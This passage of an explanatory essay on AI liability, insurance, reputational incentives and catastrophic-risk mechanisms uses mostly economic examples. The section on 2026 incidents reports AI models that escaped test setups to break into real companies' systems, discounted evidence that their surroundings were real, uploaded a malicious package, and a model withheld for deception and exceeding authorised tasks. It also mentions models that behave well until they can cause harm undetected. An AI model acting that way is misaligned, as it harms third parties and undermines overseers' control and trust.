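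An insurer's refusal to cover a model is evidence about the model's quality only if the insurer would have accepted a better one. Suppose 80 of 100 models are sound and 20 are unsound. If an insurer excludes all AI, a model it refuses still has an 80% chance of being sound. A second insurer tests each model and refuses 15 of the unsound ones and 8 of the sound ones. A model it refuses has only a 35% chance of being sound, while a model it accepts has a 94% chance.

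Most AI exclusions in 2026 are blanket exclusions. They show that insurers don't understand AI well enough to price it, which is a reason for some caution about the whole technology but not for trusting one model less than another. A firm that can't insure its AI this year may simply have an insurer that has stopped covering AI for all its customers.

Doctronic's malpractice policy explicitly covers its AI, so at least one insurer knowingly agreed to pay for an AI's mistakes. This is better evidence than a policy that didn't mention AI would be. How much better depends on whether the insurer tested the system or only read the company's answers to a questionnaire, whether the policy still applies after Doctronic retrains the model, and how much the insurer could lose. An insurer with $25 million at risk has good reason to run its own tests, while one that has capped its loss at $1 million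 might reasonably decide that thorough tests would cost more than they could save.

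## Reputation as a stake

A leading developer carries little insurance for its size, so if it sells a model with poor judgment, it mostly risks losing its own future business. Customers can stop paying for a model they no longer trust, even if nobody could prove negligence in court and the contract capped their damages.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this threat is strong enough. They imagined a market without courts to enforce promises, in which managers care only about money and buyers can't fully judge a product before they pay. In this market, if a firm sells one buyer something worse than it promised, every other buyer hears about it and none trusts the firm again.

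Let H be the yearly profit the firm earns while it keeps its promises, C the profit it could make in one year of cheating, and r its discount rate (the yearly rate at which it marks down future money). Keeping its promises is worth H/r today, and cheating is worth C/(1 + r). The firm stays honest as long as H/r is larger, which means C is less than (1 + r)/r times H. At a discount rate of 10%, a year of cheating would have to earn more than 11 times as much as an honest year to be worth more than staying honest.

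Suppose a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit from a trusted model and uses a 10% discount rate. If those profits last indefinitely, they are worth $10 billion today, or $20 billion if they grow by 5% a year. Either amount far exceeds a one-time gain of $3 billion from skimping on tests, so it would be foolish to risk losing them. But if the developer expects only two more years of such profits, they are worth about $1.7 billion, and skimping is more profitable. AI developers have reasons to expect both growth and a short run, because demand for AI is rising quickly but a rival can release a better model within months. A developer that expects to fall behind has less future profit to protect.

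The threat of losing future sales fails completely if everyone knows when the firm will stop trading. In its last year the firm has no future sales to lose, so customers will pay only for the lowest quality. The firm then has nothing to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year back to the present. An uncertain end date weakens the threat less, because the firm might still be in business next year.

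The profit in this calculation is only what the firm earns above the normal return on its money. If competition drives prices down to cost, a firm loses nothing valuable when its customers leave, even if all of them hear that it cheated. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers have to pay extra for quality they can't check, and they compare the extra to "protection money". Competing firms then spend this extra money on things that are worthless without customers, such as advertising or an expensive sign, and these serve as collateral. For an AI developer, the cost of training a model is partly such collateral. Its chips are weaker collateral because it could sell them to other companies.

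### Noticing, tracing and leaving

Customers can punish bad judgment only if they notice it. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) expect markets to respond weakly when losses are small, rare, delayed, hidden or hard to trace to a product. Losses from a chatbot's bad advice can easily fit several of these descriptions. A hospital group that uses a model for thousands of decisions can compare the results with what its doctors would have done. So reputation probably disciplines a developer better through its business customers than through individual users.

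Customers may also like bad judgment. Someone who has already decided not to see a doctor may prefer a chatbot that agrees, and recommend it to friends. Still, the need to keep customers gives a developer a reason to reduce needless refusals as well as harmful approvals, because patients can leave a service that keeps refusing safe prescription renewals. Liability, by contrast, may only make a model more cautious.

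Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know which firm made the product. A patient who gets bad advice from a clinic's app may not know whose model the app uses, and may blame the clinic or AI in general. The clinic knows and could change developers, but only if it finds out about the bad advice and can afford to switch.

Reputation also depends on customers having a better model to switch to. More competition gives them more choice, but it can also weaken a firm's incentive to protect its reputation. Trout cites research in which reputation improves safety less as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike, which makes sense if competition shrinks the profits a firm could lose. Reputation should therefore work best where customers have a few good alternatives and firms still earn healthy profits. Frontier AI has a handful of strong competitors, which is promising, though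 nobody knows how profitable they will be in ten years.

Klein and Leffler also assume that a firm knows when it is selling poor quality. An overconfident developer doesn't know this, so the threat of losing customers motivates it no better than a bond would.

### What misconduct has cost other firms

Customers have sometimes punished firms severely. Polinsky and Shavell report that Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after an outbreak of *E. coli* killed one person and made about 60 others ill. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports in the 1980s that its cars accelerated by themselves.

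These examples are less reassuring than they look. Someone had tampered with the Tylenol, and a government study later found Audi's drivers at fault, so customers punished two companies for harm that was largely not their fault. Tylenol's share also recovered to 24% by the end of the year, after the company introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. Polinsky and Shavell chose dramatic cases to show that such losses can happen, so these cases don't show how often they do.

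Customers have less reason to react when a firm hurts people other than them. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a pizza parlour would lose business if its pizzas caused food poisoning, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Oil prices may explain the rise, but motorists evidently didn't stop buying from the company in large numbers.

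Stock-market studies test this idea more systematically. They measure how much market value a firm loses after bad news, beyond what movements in the rest of the market would predict, then subtract the expected fines and damages. They treat the remaining loss as reputational, meaning that investors expect customers, suppliers or lenders to offer the firm worse terms.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) had data that made it unusually easy to isolate investors' reactions to a penalty. British financial regulators used to say nothing about an investigation until they had finished it and set the fine, and shareholder lawsuits were practically unknown in Britain, so investors learned almost everything on one day. The study started with all 341 enforcement announcements between January 2001 and January 2011. Firms that had wronged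 their customers or investors suffered reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine, on average. Share prices didn't fall when firms had harmed third parties, for instance through failures over money laundering. In the 2011 version of the paper, such announcements had, if anything, a weakly positive effect.

*The cost to firms of cooking the books*, by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, shows a similar contrast in the United States. It covers all 585 firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, and reputational losses were more than 7.5 times as large. According to the University of Washington, for each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the misrepresentation was revealed, plus 36 cents in expected legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

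Polluters, whose victims are mostly strangers to them, suffered less reputational damage. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that the fall in a polluter's market value was about as large as its legal penalties, so little of the fall could be attributed to lost reputation. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report, though the researchers could document fines for only 148 of the violations. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with more recent data and again found no significant reputational loss on average.

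Bribery fits the pattern less well. Its victims are often rival bidders or the public, yet *Corporate Reputation's Invisible Hand* attributes 81.8% of lost share value to reputation. Some of that may be the value of contracts that a firm could win only by paying bribes. But investors may also reason that managers who bribe officials will cheat shareholders too. If so, harm to strangers can damage a firm's reputation when it reveals something the firm's partners care about.

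The multiples of seven and nine probably don't carry over to AI. Fraud suggests dishonest management, while a bad medical answer may look like a mistake that any developer's model could make. Armour and colleagues also found smaller reputational losses at larger firms, and some of the world's largest firms own several of the leading models. The contrast between harm to customers and harm to strangers is better supported. When the victim is a stranger, as Hugging Face was, the law may have to give the developer most of its reason to take care.

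### Could markets replace lawsuits?

Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability may not be worth its cost for many widely sold products, because market pressure and safety regulation already make those products fairly safe. Suppose a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of injuries. Informed buyers will pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, so the maker will add it without the threat of a lawsuit. Lawsuits, meanwhile, cost more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive.

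They found no statistical evidence that liability had made private aircraft, cars or a common childhood vaccine safer. They think liability does more good for products with few buyers, which get little press attention, and for bystanders. They say they are not calling for an immediate change in the law.

ChatGPT seems to fit the argument well. It has an enormous number of users, journalists watch it closely, and OpenAI would lose a great deal of money if people stopped trusting it.

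Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that the evidence is far too weak to justify abolishing a whole body of law. They say aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, since an aircraft is useless if it can't stay in the air, and its maker would work hard to prevent crashes even without liability. They point to a study of car safety in which liability contributed to most of the improvements examined and seemed to speed up some of them. In interviews published in 1983, executives at large firms said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though they were often unsure what the law required.

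Goldberg and Zipursky also object that markets react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them. Customers often learn about a danger because somebody sued. If legislators abolished these lawsuits, newspapers would have less to report and market pressure would weaken too.

This last objection is especially strong for chatbots. Conversations with them are private, and much of what the public knows about how they talked to suicidal teenagers comes from complaints that families filed in court. The Raines' allegation about OpenAI's blocking technology, for example, concerns something a customer would struggle to discover alone. Polinsky and Shavell's argument also relies partly on regulation, but no American agency approves general-purpose chatbots before release, as the FDA does for drugs.

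Goldberg and Zipursky add that even if markets and liability did the same job, that alone would not be a reason to give up one rather than the other. They also think people should be able to hold a company to account for wrongfully injuring them, whether or not doing so makes the next product safer. A patient might accept that OpenAI's reputation keeps its models reasonably good and still want OpenAI to answer for the one time its model failed badly.

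Polinsky and Shavell's point about cost still holds. If a bad answer costs someone $3,000, a lawsuit over it will probably cost both sides more than that, so losing a customer may be the only penalty the developer faces.

### When one accident hurts every developer

People who can't tell developers apart may avoid all of them after one has an accident. Trout warns of an accident that would damage the whole industry's reputation, and calls it an "AI Three Mile Island" after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant.

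Suppose five equal developers would each lose $10 billion of future profits if any one of them caused such an accident. One developer has a 10% chance of causing it and could halve that chance for $2 billion. The precaution would save the industry $2.5 billion on average, which is more than it costs. But the developer would save only $500 million and its rivals would save the rest, so it skips the precaution. If customers blamed only that developer, and it stood to lose the whole $50 billion, it would pay for the precaution.

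The four rivals have good reason to intervene, since the precaution is worth $2 billion to them. If they contributed $1.6 billion and the developer paid the other $400 million, everyone would be better off. They could also agree on common tests and refuse to work with anyone who skipped them. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. But each rival would still prefer that the other three pay, and AI developers are more secretive with competitors about their models than power companies are about their reactors.

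Rivals also have less reason to help prevent an accident if they expect to gain from it. If customers left the careless developer for the other four, those four might welcome its failure. Developers are therefore most likely to police each other when the public blames the whole industry, which is also when each has the least reason to be careful on its own.

### A summer of intrusions

In 2026, the leading developers had a chance to learn whom customers would blame for a model's actions. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious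 package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and Google later confirmed something similar. Counting Anthropic's intrusions and the break-in at Hugging Face, four leading developers had such incidents within a few months. A customer who left Anthropic over its intrusions would have had trouble finding a leading developer without one, so each company probably risked losing fewer customers to rivals than if it had been the only one with an intrusion.

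The victims were strangers, and Trout uses almost this case, a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, as an example of harm to third parties. The evidence from polluters suggests that reputation would matter little here. But while a pizza parlour's reckless driver doesn't affect its pizzas, a model that keeps attacking a real company despite signs that it is real may also disregard similar signs inside a customer's own network. Customers who understand this have a selfish reason to care about the harm to strangers.

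In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That presumably makes some of its tests less realistic. The company may have accepted that to protect its reputation, to avoid lawsuits or because its staff thought it was right, and an outsider can't separate these motives.

OpenAI gave up something more obviously valuable when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

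Klein and Leffler's theory would predict this decision, because paying customers would have been the first to suffer from a deceptive model and OpenAI has many years of possible sales to protect. Of these cases, the decision is also the best example of a developer acting on a model's judgment before it could harm the public. But OpenAI could keep selling its existing models in the meantime, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision shows that the company will accept a delay of a month or two to protect its reputation, but not what it would do if a rival were about to take half its customers.

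The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, challenged Anthropic's reputation on 18 November by organising a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). They objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited its February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

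A company that advertises its caution has more to lose from such a charge than one that doesn't. In Klein and Leffler's terms, Anthropic has posted its safety record as collateral, and the signers of the statement tried to make it forfeit some. But they were judging the company's strategy and its broken commitments, so the statement would be little help to a clinic deciding which model renews prescriptions better.

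### Looking for the cost

It would be hard to measure what these events cost the companies. Anthropic had no public share price when it disclosed the intrusions or when the statement appeared, so nobody could apply Armour and colleagues' method to it. Google and Meta have share prices, but investors were reacting to enormous spending on data centres at the same time. Revenue is almost as hard to interpret in a booming industry. A developer whose sales grew by 8% in a month instead of 10% because some customers stayed away would have lost business and still reported record sales.

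Anthropic expects that damage to its reputation can drive customers away. According to Nolan, the company warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" from its dispute with the Pentagon, and says that customers may delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. That refusal wasn't a failure of a model's judgment. Customers can punish a developer for the limits it sets as well as for its mistakes, and a developer that fears losing them may relax a limit that protects other people.

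### The price of admitting it

Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). The worry is reasonable, since the advocacy groups suing five AI companies have already cited incidents such as the false report to the Philadelphia police.

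Suppose a developer discovers that its model has broken into a stranger's system. Admitting this would cost it $100 million in lost business and legal trouble. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, in which case the cover-up would cost $300 million. Silence therefore costs $60 million on average, so a developer that cares only about money keeps quiet. It would admit the break-in if the chance of discovery rose to 50%, because silence would then cost $150 million on average. It would also do so if customers and courts treated prompt reports leniently enough to bring the cost of admitting it below $60 million.

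A developer can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year. One searches its logs carefully and reports eight, while the other barely looks and reports two. Customers who only count reports will choose the second developer, so the first will have paid for a search that lost it business. The lawyers who discouraged written records after cyberattacks had a similar incentive.

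This is a serious weakness in reputation as a stake, because customers depend on developers for much of the information they would need to punish them. Incidents that developers admit should still have consequences. Hugging Face had a legitimate complaint however the news came out, and a developer that could escape all consequences by confessing would have little reason to prevent the next break-in. But customers and courts can treat concealment much more harshly than the incident itself. A legal duty to report incidents would also help, because a report would no longer make an honest developer look unusually dangerous. The duty would cover only incidents that developers had found, so someone outside the company would also have to check how hard each developer was looking.

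## Catastrophic harm beyond what any firm or insurer can pay

US regulators value a life at about $10 million when they assess a safety rule, a figure that came up in Weil's AXRP interview. At that rate, an AI disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. No developer or insurer has close to that much money, and a larger disaster could leave nobody to pay or claim compensation.

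| Size of the harm | Example | Who can still pay | What the developer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond one firm | A developer with $20 billion causes $30 billion of harm | The developer, its insurers and any other firm that a court holds responsible | Everything it owns, and its future profits |
| Beyond the insurance market | AI helps someone to start a pandemic that costs trillions | Governments, and perhaps the rest of the AI industry for a small part | The same as for $30 billion |
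| Beyond any court | Human extinction, or a collapse that ends working courts | Nobody | Its people's lives, along with everyone else's |

Weil told AXRP that insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion, and Trout estimated that one company could buy at most about $20 billion in coverage. Alphabet could pay for some harms that its insurers couldn't, but some past disasters have cost far more than either limit. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States.

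Liability and reputation still give a developer a reason to prevent a $30 billion accident. But once the developer faces bankruptcy, as Weil wrote in Noema, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Reputational loss is limited too, because a developer can't lose more than all its customers.

An insurer likewise pays nothing for harm above its policy limit. If the limit is $10 billion, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of $10 trillion in harm costs the insurer an average of $1 million a year, while the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Even a perfectly accurate premium would therefore leave out 99.9% of the expected harm. Weil (2026) accepts this in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, and proposes requiring insurers to disclose their estimates of extreme risks and holding them accountable for false ones.

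If nobody survives to sue, the only stake left is that the developer's own people would die too. That stake is real but tiny next to the harm. Weil gives the example of a developer with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. This could look like a good bet to the developer but a terrible one to everybody else.

American law also undervalues deaths. Weil explains that in almost every state, damages for a wrongful death leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. He doubts any court would go that far, but he wants legislators to change the rule because it sets damages too low for every fatal accident.

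### If everyone expects a rescue

Developers know that governments usually help after a disaster. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that no government can credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without relief. Expecting this help makes developers careless, an effect economists call *charity hazard*.

Whether a developer takes precautions can depend on whom it expects the government to rescue. For the owners of the $300 billion developer, a $300 million precaution would save $500 million on average. If they see a 50% chance that the government would pay the damages and keep the company in business, the precaution saves them only $250 million on average, less than it costs, so they skip it. If they expect the government to compensate the victims but let the owners lose their money, the precaution is still worth buying.

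A government could announce the second policy in advance, but it might struggle to keep to it after a disaster. Hospitals and banks might depend on the company's models, and its engineers might be best able to stop the damage. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, add that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared, so letting one fail could hurt millions of savers.

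A government can quickly become an insurer after a catastrophe, as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues put the losses from deaths and destroyed property at about $56 billion in 2026 dollars, and the total economic loss at about $150 billion. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies, which grounded airlines and halted building projects whose lenders required cover. Congress responded with a *backstop*, a promise to share the cost of extreme attacks with insurers. This brought insurers back to the market, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

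### Paying for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes addressing uninsurable harm by charging developers punitive damages for disasters that nearly happened. These damages would "pull forward" the liability a developer would escape in a real catastrophe. In his example, an AI system manipulates people into joining a dangerous clinical trial. It might injure only a few hundred people, but its developer couldn't have known the harm would be so limited. The court would make the developer compensate those people and also pay for the larger risk it took.

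Suppose releasing a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm, or $1 billion on average. It also creates a 1-in-100 chance of a smaller, related incident for which a court can award damages. For the developer to expect to pay $1 billion, punitive damages in that incident would have to be $100 billion.

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each claimant's share, S:

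S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, here $1 billion. CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. If the incident does $50 million of harm to one claimant and had a 1% chance of happening, CT is $500,000, so CP/CT is 100 and the award, N × CP/CT, is $100 billion.

The last fraction directs more of the money to the incidents most closely tied to the risk of catastrophe. EP measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce that risk. If halving the expected injury would halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1, and if it would cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries the model might cause. For the same loss, a company attacked by a model that had escaped from a test would therefore receive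 far more than a customer whom the model had quoted the wrong price.

Weil also suggests estimating CT mostly by adding up the harm the system has actually done. This method works only if an incident was almost certain. In this example, it would raise CT to $50 million and cut the award to $1 billion, so the developer would expect to pay $10 million for a risk worth $1 billion.

Few developers could pay a $100 billion near-miss award, and one with $20 billion would pay only a fifth of it. The award would still be much better than ordinary liability, because it would raise that developer's expected loss from $2 million (a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $20 billion in a catastrophe) to about $200 million.

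Weil worries that developers might prevent small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. His formula is supposed to remove the incentive to do this, but it fails when a developer can't pay the full award. If a developer halves the chance of an incident and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the award doubles to $200 billion and the expected payment stays at $1 billion. But a developer with $100 billion can pay only half of that award, so its expected payment falls to $500 million. It therefore profits from preventing the incidents that would have served as warnings, even though the catastrophic risk is the same.

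#### Will there be a warning?

The proposal also fails if a catastrophe happens without a smaller incident first. A very capable model might behave well until it could cause enormous harm and get away with it. Weil replies that the courts don't need many cases. If developers expect a near miss would probably come first, the threat of damages can make them careful before anyone has sued. He concedes in *The limits of liability* that the approach would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce warnings.

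Weil's case is stronger after the events of 2026, when models from several developers broke into real companies' systems. He argues that the Hugging Face break-in revealed weakened safeguards and breached containment, the same failures that the gravest scenarios would involve. So at least some dangerous tendencies show up early, but later ones may not, especially in models that are better at recognising tests.

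#### Can a court estimate the odds?

A jury would also have to quantify the risk of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil suggests that experts estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the model could follow it and then the chance that it would. If both are 1%, the chance of that catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from the routes they identify gives a minimum for N, since they will have missed some. The experts would have to judge the risk as it should have looked when the developer released the model, without using what the incident later revealed.

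Experts disagree enormously about such numbers. If one testifies that the chance is 1 in 1,000 and another that it is 1 in a million, the award in this example could be $1 trillion or $1 billion. Weil replies that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they aren't biased overall. He adds that regulators would need to know even more, because they have to estimate the risk and also decide what developers should do about it.

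I find the second point stronger than the first. Random errors cancel out only if developers can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. If a developer has $100 billion and the correct award is also $100 billion, it will pay all of a mistaken $1 billion award but only a tenth of a mistaken $1 trillion award. Its payments will be too low on average even if the juries' guesses are right on average.

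#### Would the Constitution allow it?

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and constitutional due process limits their size relative to the victim's loss. An award of $100 billion for $50 million of harm would be 2,000 times the loss. Weil's summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, adds that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on injuries that never occurred.

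Weil doesn't expect judges to make these changes on their own. He thinks a state legislature could drop the recklessness requirement and warn developers clearly in advance, which might meet part of the constitutional objection. He admits that legislators almost never make it easier to sue, but he hopes that a public frightened enough to consider banning some models would see such a law as the moderate option.

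Trout's more practical objection is that a developer facing damages for a vaguely related risk may not know what to fix, and could decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Weil would require liability insurance as well, so that a more cautious company also has to approve the risk. But the insurer's losses are also limited, so it would ignore most of a $100 billion award.

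### How nuclear power pays for accidents

Congress faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1950s, when power companies wanted a limit on what a reactor accident could cost them. It passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describe how the act now divides the cost of an accident that harms the public:

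- Private insurance for the site pays the first $500 million. In 2025 the average site paid a premium of about $1.5 million for this.
- The owners of all 95 covered reactors share the next $15 billion equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.
- A surcharge of 5% can raise each reactor's share to $165.9 million, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
- Above that, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to pay.

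The reactor's owner takes on all legal responsibility, so victims don't have to work out whether a supplier or designer was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Victims might still wait years for their money, because no reactor's owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year, and collecting the full amount at that rate would take nearly seven years.

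The Congressional Research Service points out that the act doesn't say where money for the top layer would come from, so Trout and colleagues are too generous in describing that layer as the government's. This hasn't been tested, because no American accident has exceeded the first layer. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident at one American site would be limited to $47.8 billion.

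#### Inspectors and the cap

American Nuclear Insurers sells the first layer, and its engineers inspect the plants. It gives owners its reports and recommendations, according to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, insures the plants themselves. Its cover includes at least $1.06 billion that regulators require for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged site. Its members must join the inspection institute that the industry set up after Three Mile Island. When a power company once ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the company's two top executives.

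Trout argues that capping liability doesn't have to make firms less careful. A firm can't lose more than it has, so its liability is already capped in practice. If the law sets a cap well above the firm's assets and requires the firm to insure up to that amount, more money is at stake than under unlimited liability. He suspects that raising an AI developer's cap far above $200 billion would reduce how much AI it builds without making it more careful.

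This is a good argument for a cap in general, but Price-Anderson doesn't quite fit it. Suppose the owner of a single reactor carelessly causes $10 billion of damage to the public. Its insurer pays $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors share the other $9.5 billion at $100 million per reactor. The careless owner pays the same $100 million as a blameless owner of one reactor elsewhere. Its main loss is the reactor itself. The threat of that loss, along with inspectors, probably does more to make owners careful than liability to the public does.

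#### Why AI is different

Five leading AI developers paying $165.9 million each would raise only $830 million. Each would have to promise about $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's shared layer, and $2 trillion to cover $10 trillion in harm. A reactor accident also happens in a known place and releases something instruments can measure, while an AI disaster could involve several companies' models and damage a hundred countries at once.

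Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that catastrophic harm from AI could exceed any single state's ability to respond. An American backstop might pay American victims and leave everyone else to sue across borders. Tran also questions why the public should underwrite a private technology's risks when the public benefit isn't clear. The nuclear industry at least supplies electricity and is closely supervised by a regulator that licenses each reactor, but no American agency licenses frontier models.

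### Insuring one another

Trout would adapt the nuclear industry's mutual insurer to a narrower role. His proposed law would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual they own together, and would bar *pure captives*, insurers owned by a single developer, because they bring in no outside money or opinion.

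Five members is very few for an insurer. If the mutual had to cover $50 billion, each member would need to commit $10 billion. An AI disaster would probably lower the share prices of all five, so they'd have to raise the money just when investors were selling. Trout and colleagues reply that a mutual can work with traditional insurers and reinsurers, and that preventing losses is the cheapest way to reduce the money it needs. With so few members, its engineers could get to know each one well. I think this reply works for harms in the tens of billions of dollars but doesn't help much with a pandemic.

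A mutual would also give developers some power over whether a rival can afford to release its next model. Trout's earlier nuclear paper treats mutuals and regulated premiums as separate remedies for an insurer's monopoly. An AI mutual might need regulated premiums too, along with managers who don't answer to any single member.

Under Friedman's *shared residual liability*, if one developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the others would have to pay the remaining damages. They would not have to form an insurer first. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky it was, and might include its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

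If a developer with $20 billion causes $100 billion of harm, the other developers divide the remaining $80 billion, and one that accounts for 40% of their combined risk pays $32 billion. That potential liability should give it a strong interest in the first developer's safety tests. The developers might agree on common standards, share safety research or set up a mutual insurer, though they might need an exemption from competition law to do so.

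One objection is moral hazard, because a developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay for the harm. Friedman replies that the rivals could owe nothing until the developer has lost everything it has, just as it would today. The remaining losses would then fall on the rivals, which can do something about the developer's recklessness, instead of on the victims.

He acknowledges that bankrupting a developer that was about to make a major safety discovery could leave the world worse off, especially if a more reckless company bought what remained. The law could require the other developers to pay sooner and treat the money as a loan. But any such exception brings back some of the moral hazard, and developers would lobby hard to qualify for it.

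Sharing liability among developers also can't raise more money than the industry has. Five similar developers can pay only about five times as much as one. Sharing also depends on a court first finding somebody liable, which is far from certain for a model's decisions.

### A fee based on what experts believe

Trout also proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. In return, the government would protect them from liability for disasters too large to insure. The fee would equal the expected harm, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm would mean a $1 billion fee. Weil's near-miss award would cost the same on average, but the developer would pay Trout's fee for certain and in advance, instead of facing a small chance of a $100 billion bill it couldn't pay.

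The government set each nuclear plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power by a fixed rate, so the fee gave the owner no reason to run the plant more safely. To avoid this problem, Trout wants the fee for AI developers to depend on risk. A government agency would estimate how bad each potential disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood in a regular survey.

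Experts might give careless or dishonest answers, so Trout would pay them using a method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. It works like this:

1. The government asks 100 experts whether the chance of a certain disaster is above 1 in 10,000. It also asks each of them how many of the others will say yes.
2. On average, they predict that 25 will say yes. In fact 40 do.
3. "Yes" is more common than the group predicted, so the experts who said yes earn a reward. "No" is less common than predicted, so those who said no earn less.

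The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An expert who thinks the risk is high will usually expect more colleagues to agree than a sceptical expert would. That expert expects the group to underestimate how many people will answer "yes", so the honest answer also looks like the most profitable one. This holds only if each expert believes most of the others are answering honestly.

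Developers have a reason to lie, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber them. He would also either raise the rewards dramatically or ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Developers could still agree to play down one another's risks, so he would fine them heavily for colluding and reward whistleblowers.

His sample question is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based only on that estimate would repeat the nuclear mistake, because a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same if they used the same amount of computing power. For the fee to reward care, the survey would need questions about particular developers, and the experts would have to know what those developers were doing.

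In the AXRP interview, Weil raised a deeper problem with taxes of this kind. If anyone could measure a model's risk accurately before its release, the government could simply decide whether to allow it. He prefers to wait for an incident, which reveals more. Trout would reply that the survey combines what many people know privately, including engineers who can report a risk without revealing the secrets behind it. Trout and colleagues also suggest that governments could contribute results from classified tests. But the survey rewards experts for honesty, and honest experts can all make the same mistake, which may not be exposed by a disaster until it is too late.

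In the meantime, Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, topping up projects that many developers chose to support. This favours research that helps the whole industry. Under the formula he recommends, five developers giving $1 million each would bring a project's total to $25 million, while one developer giving $5 million would attract no extra money.

### Selling the risk to investors

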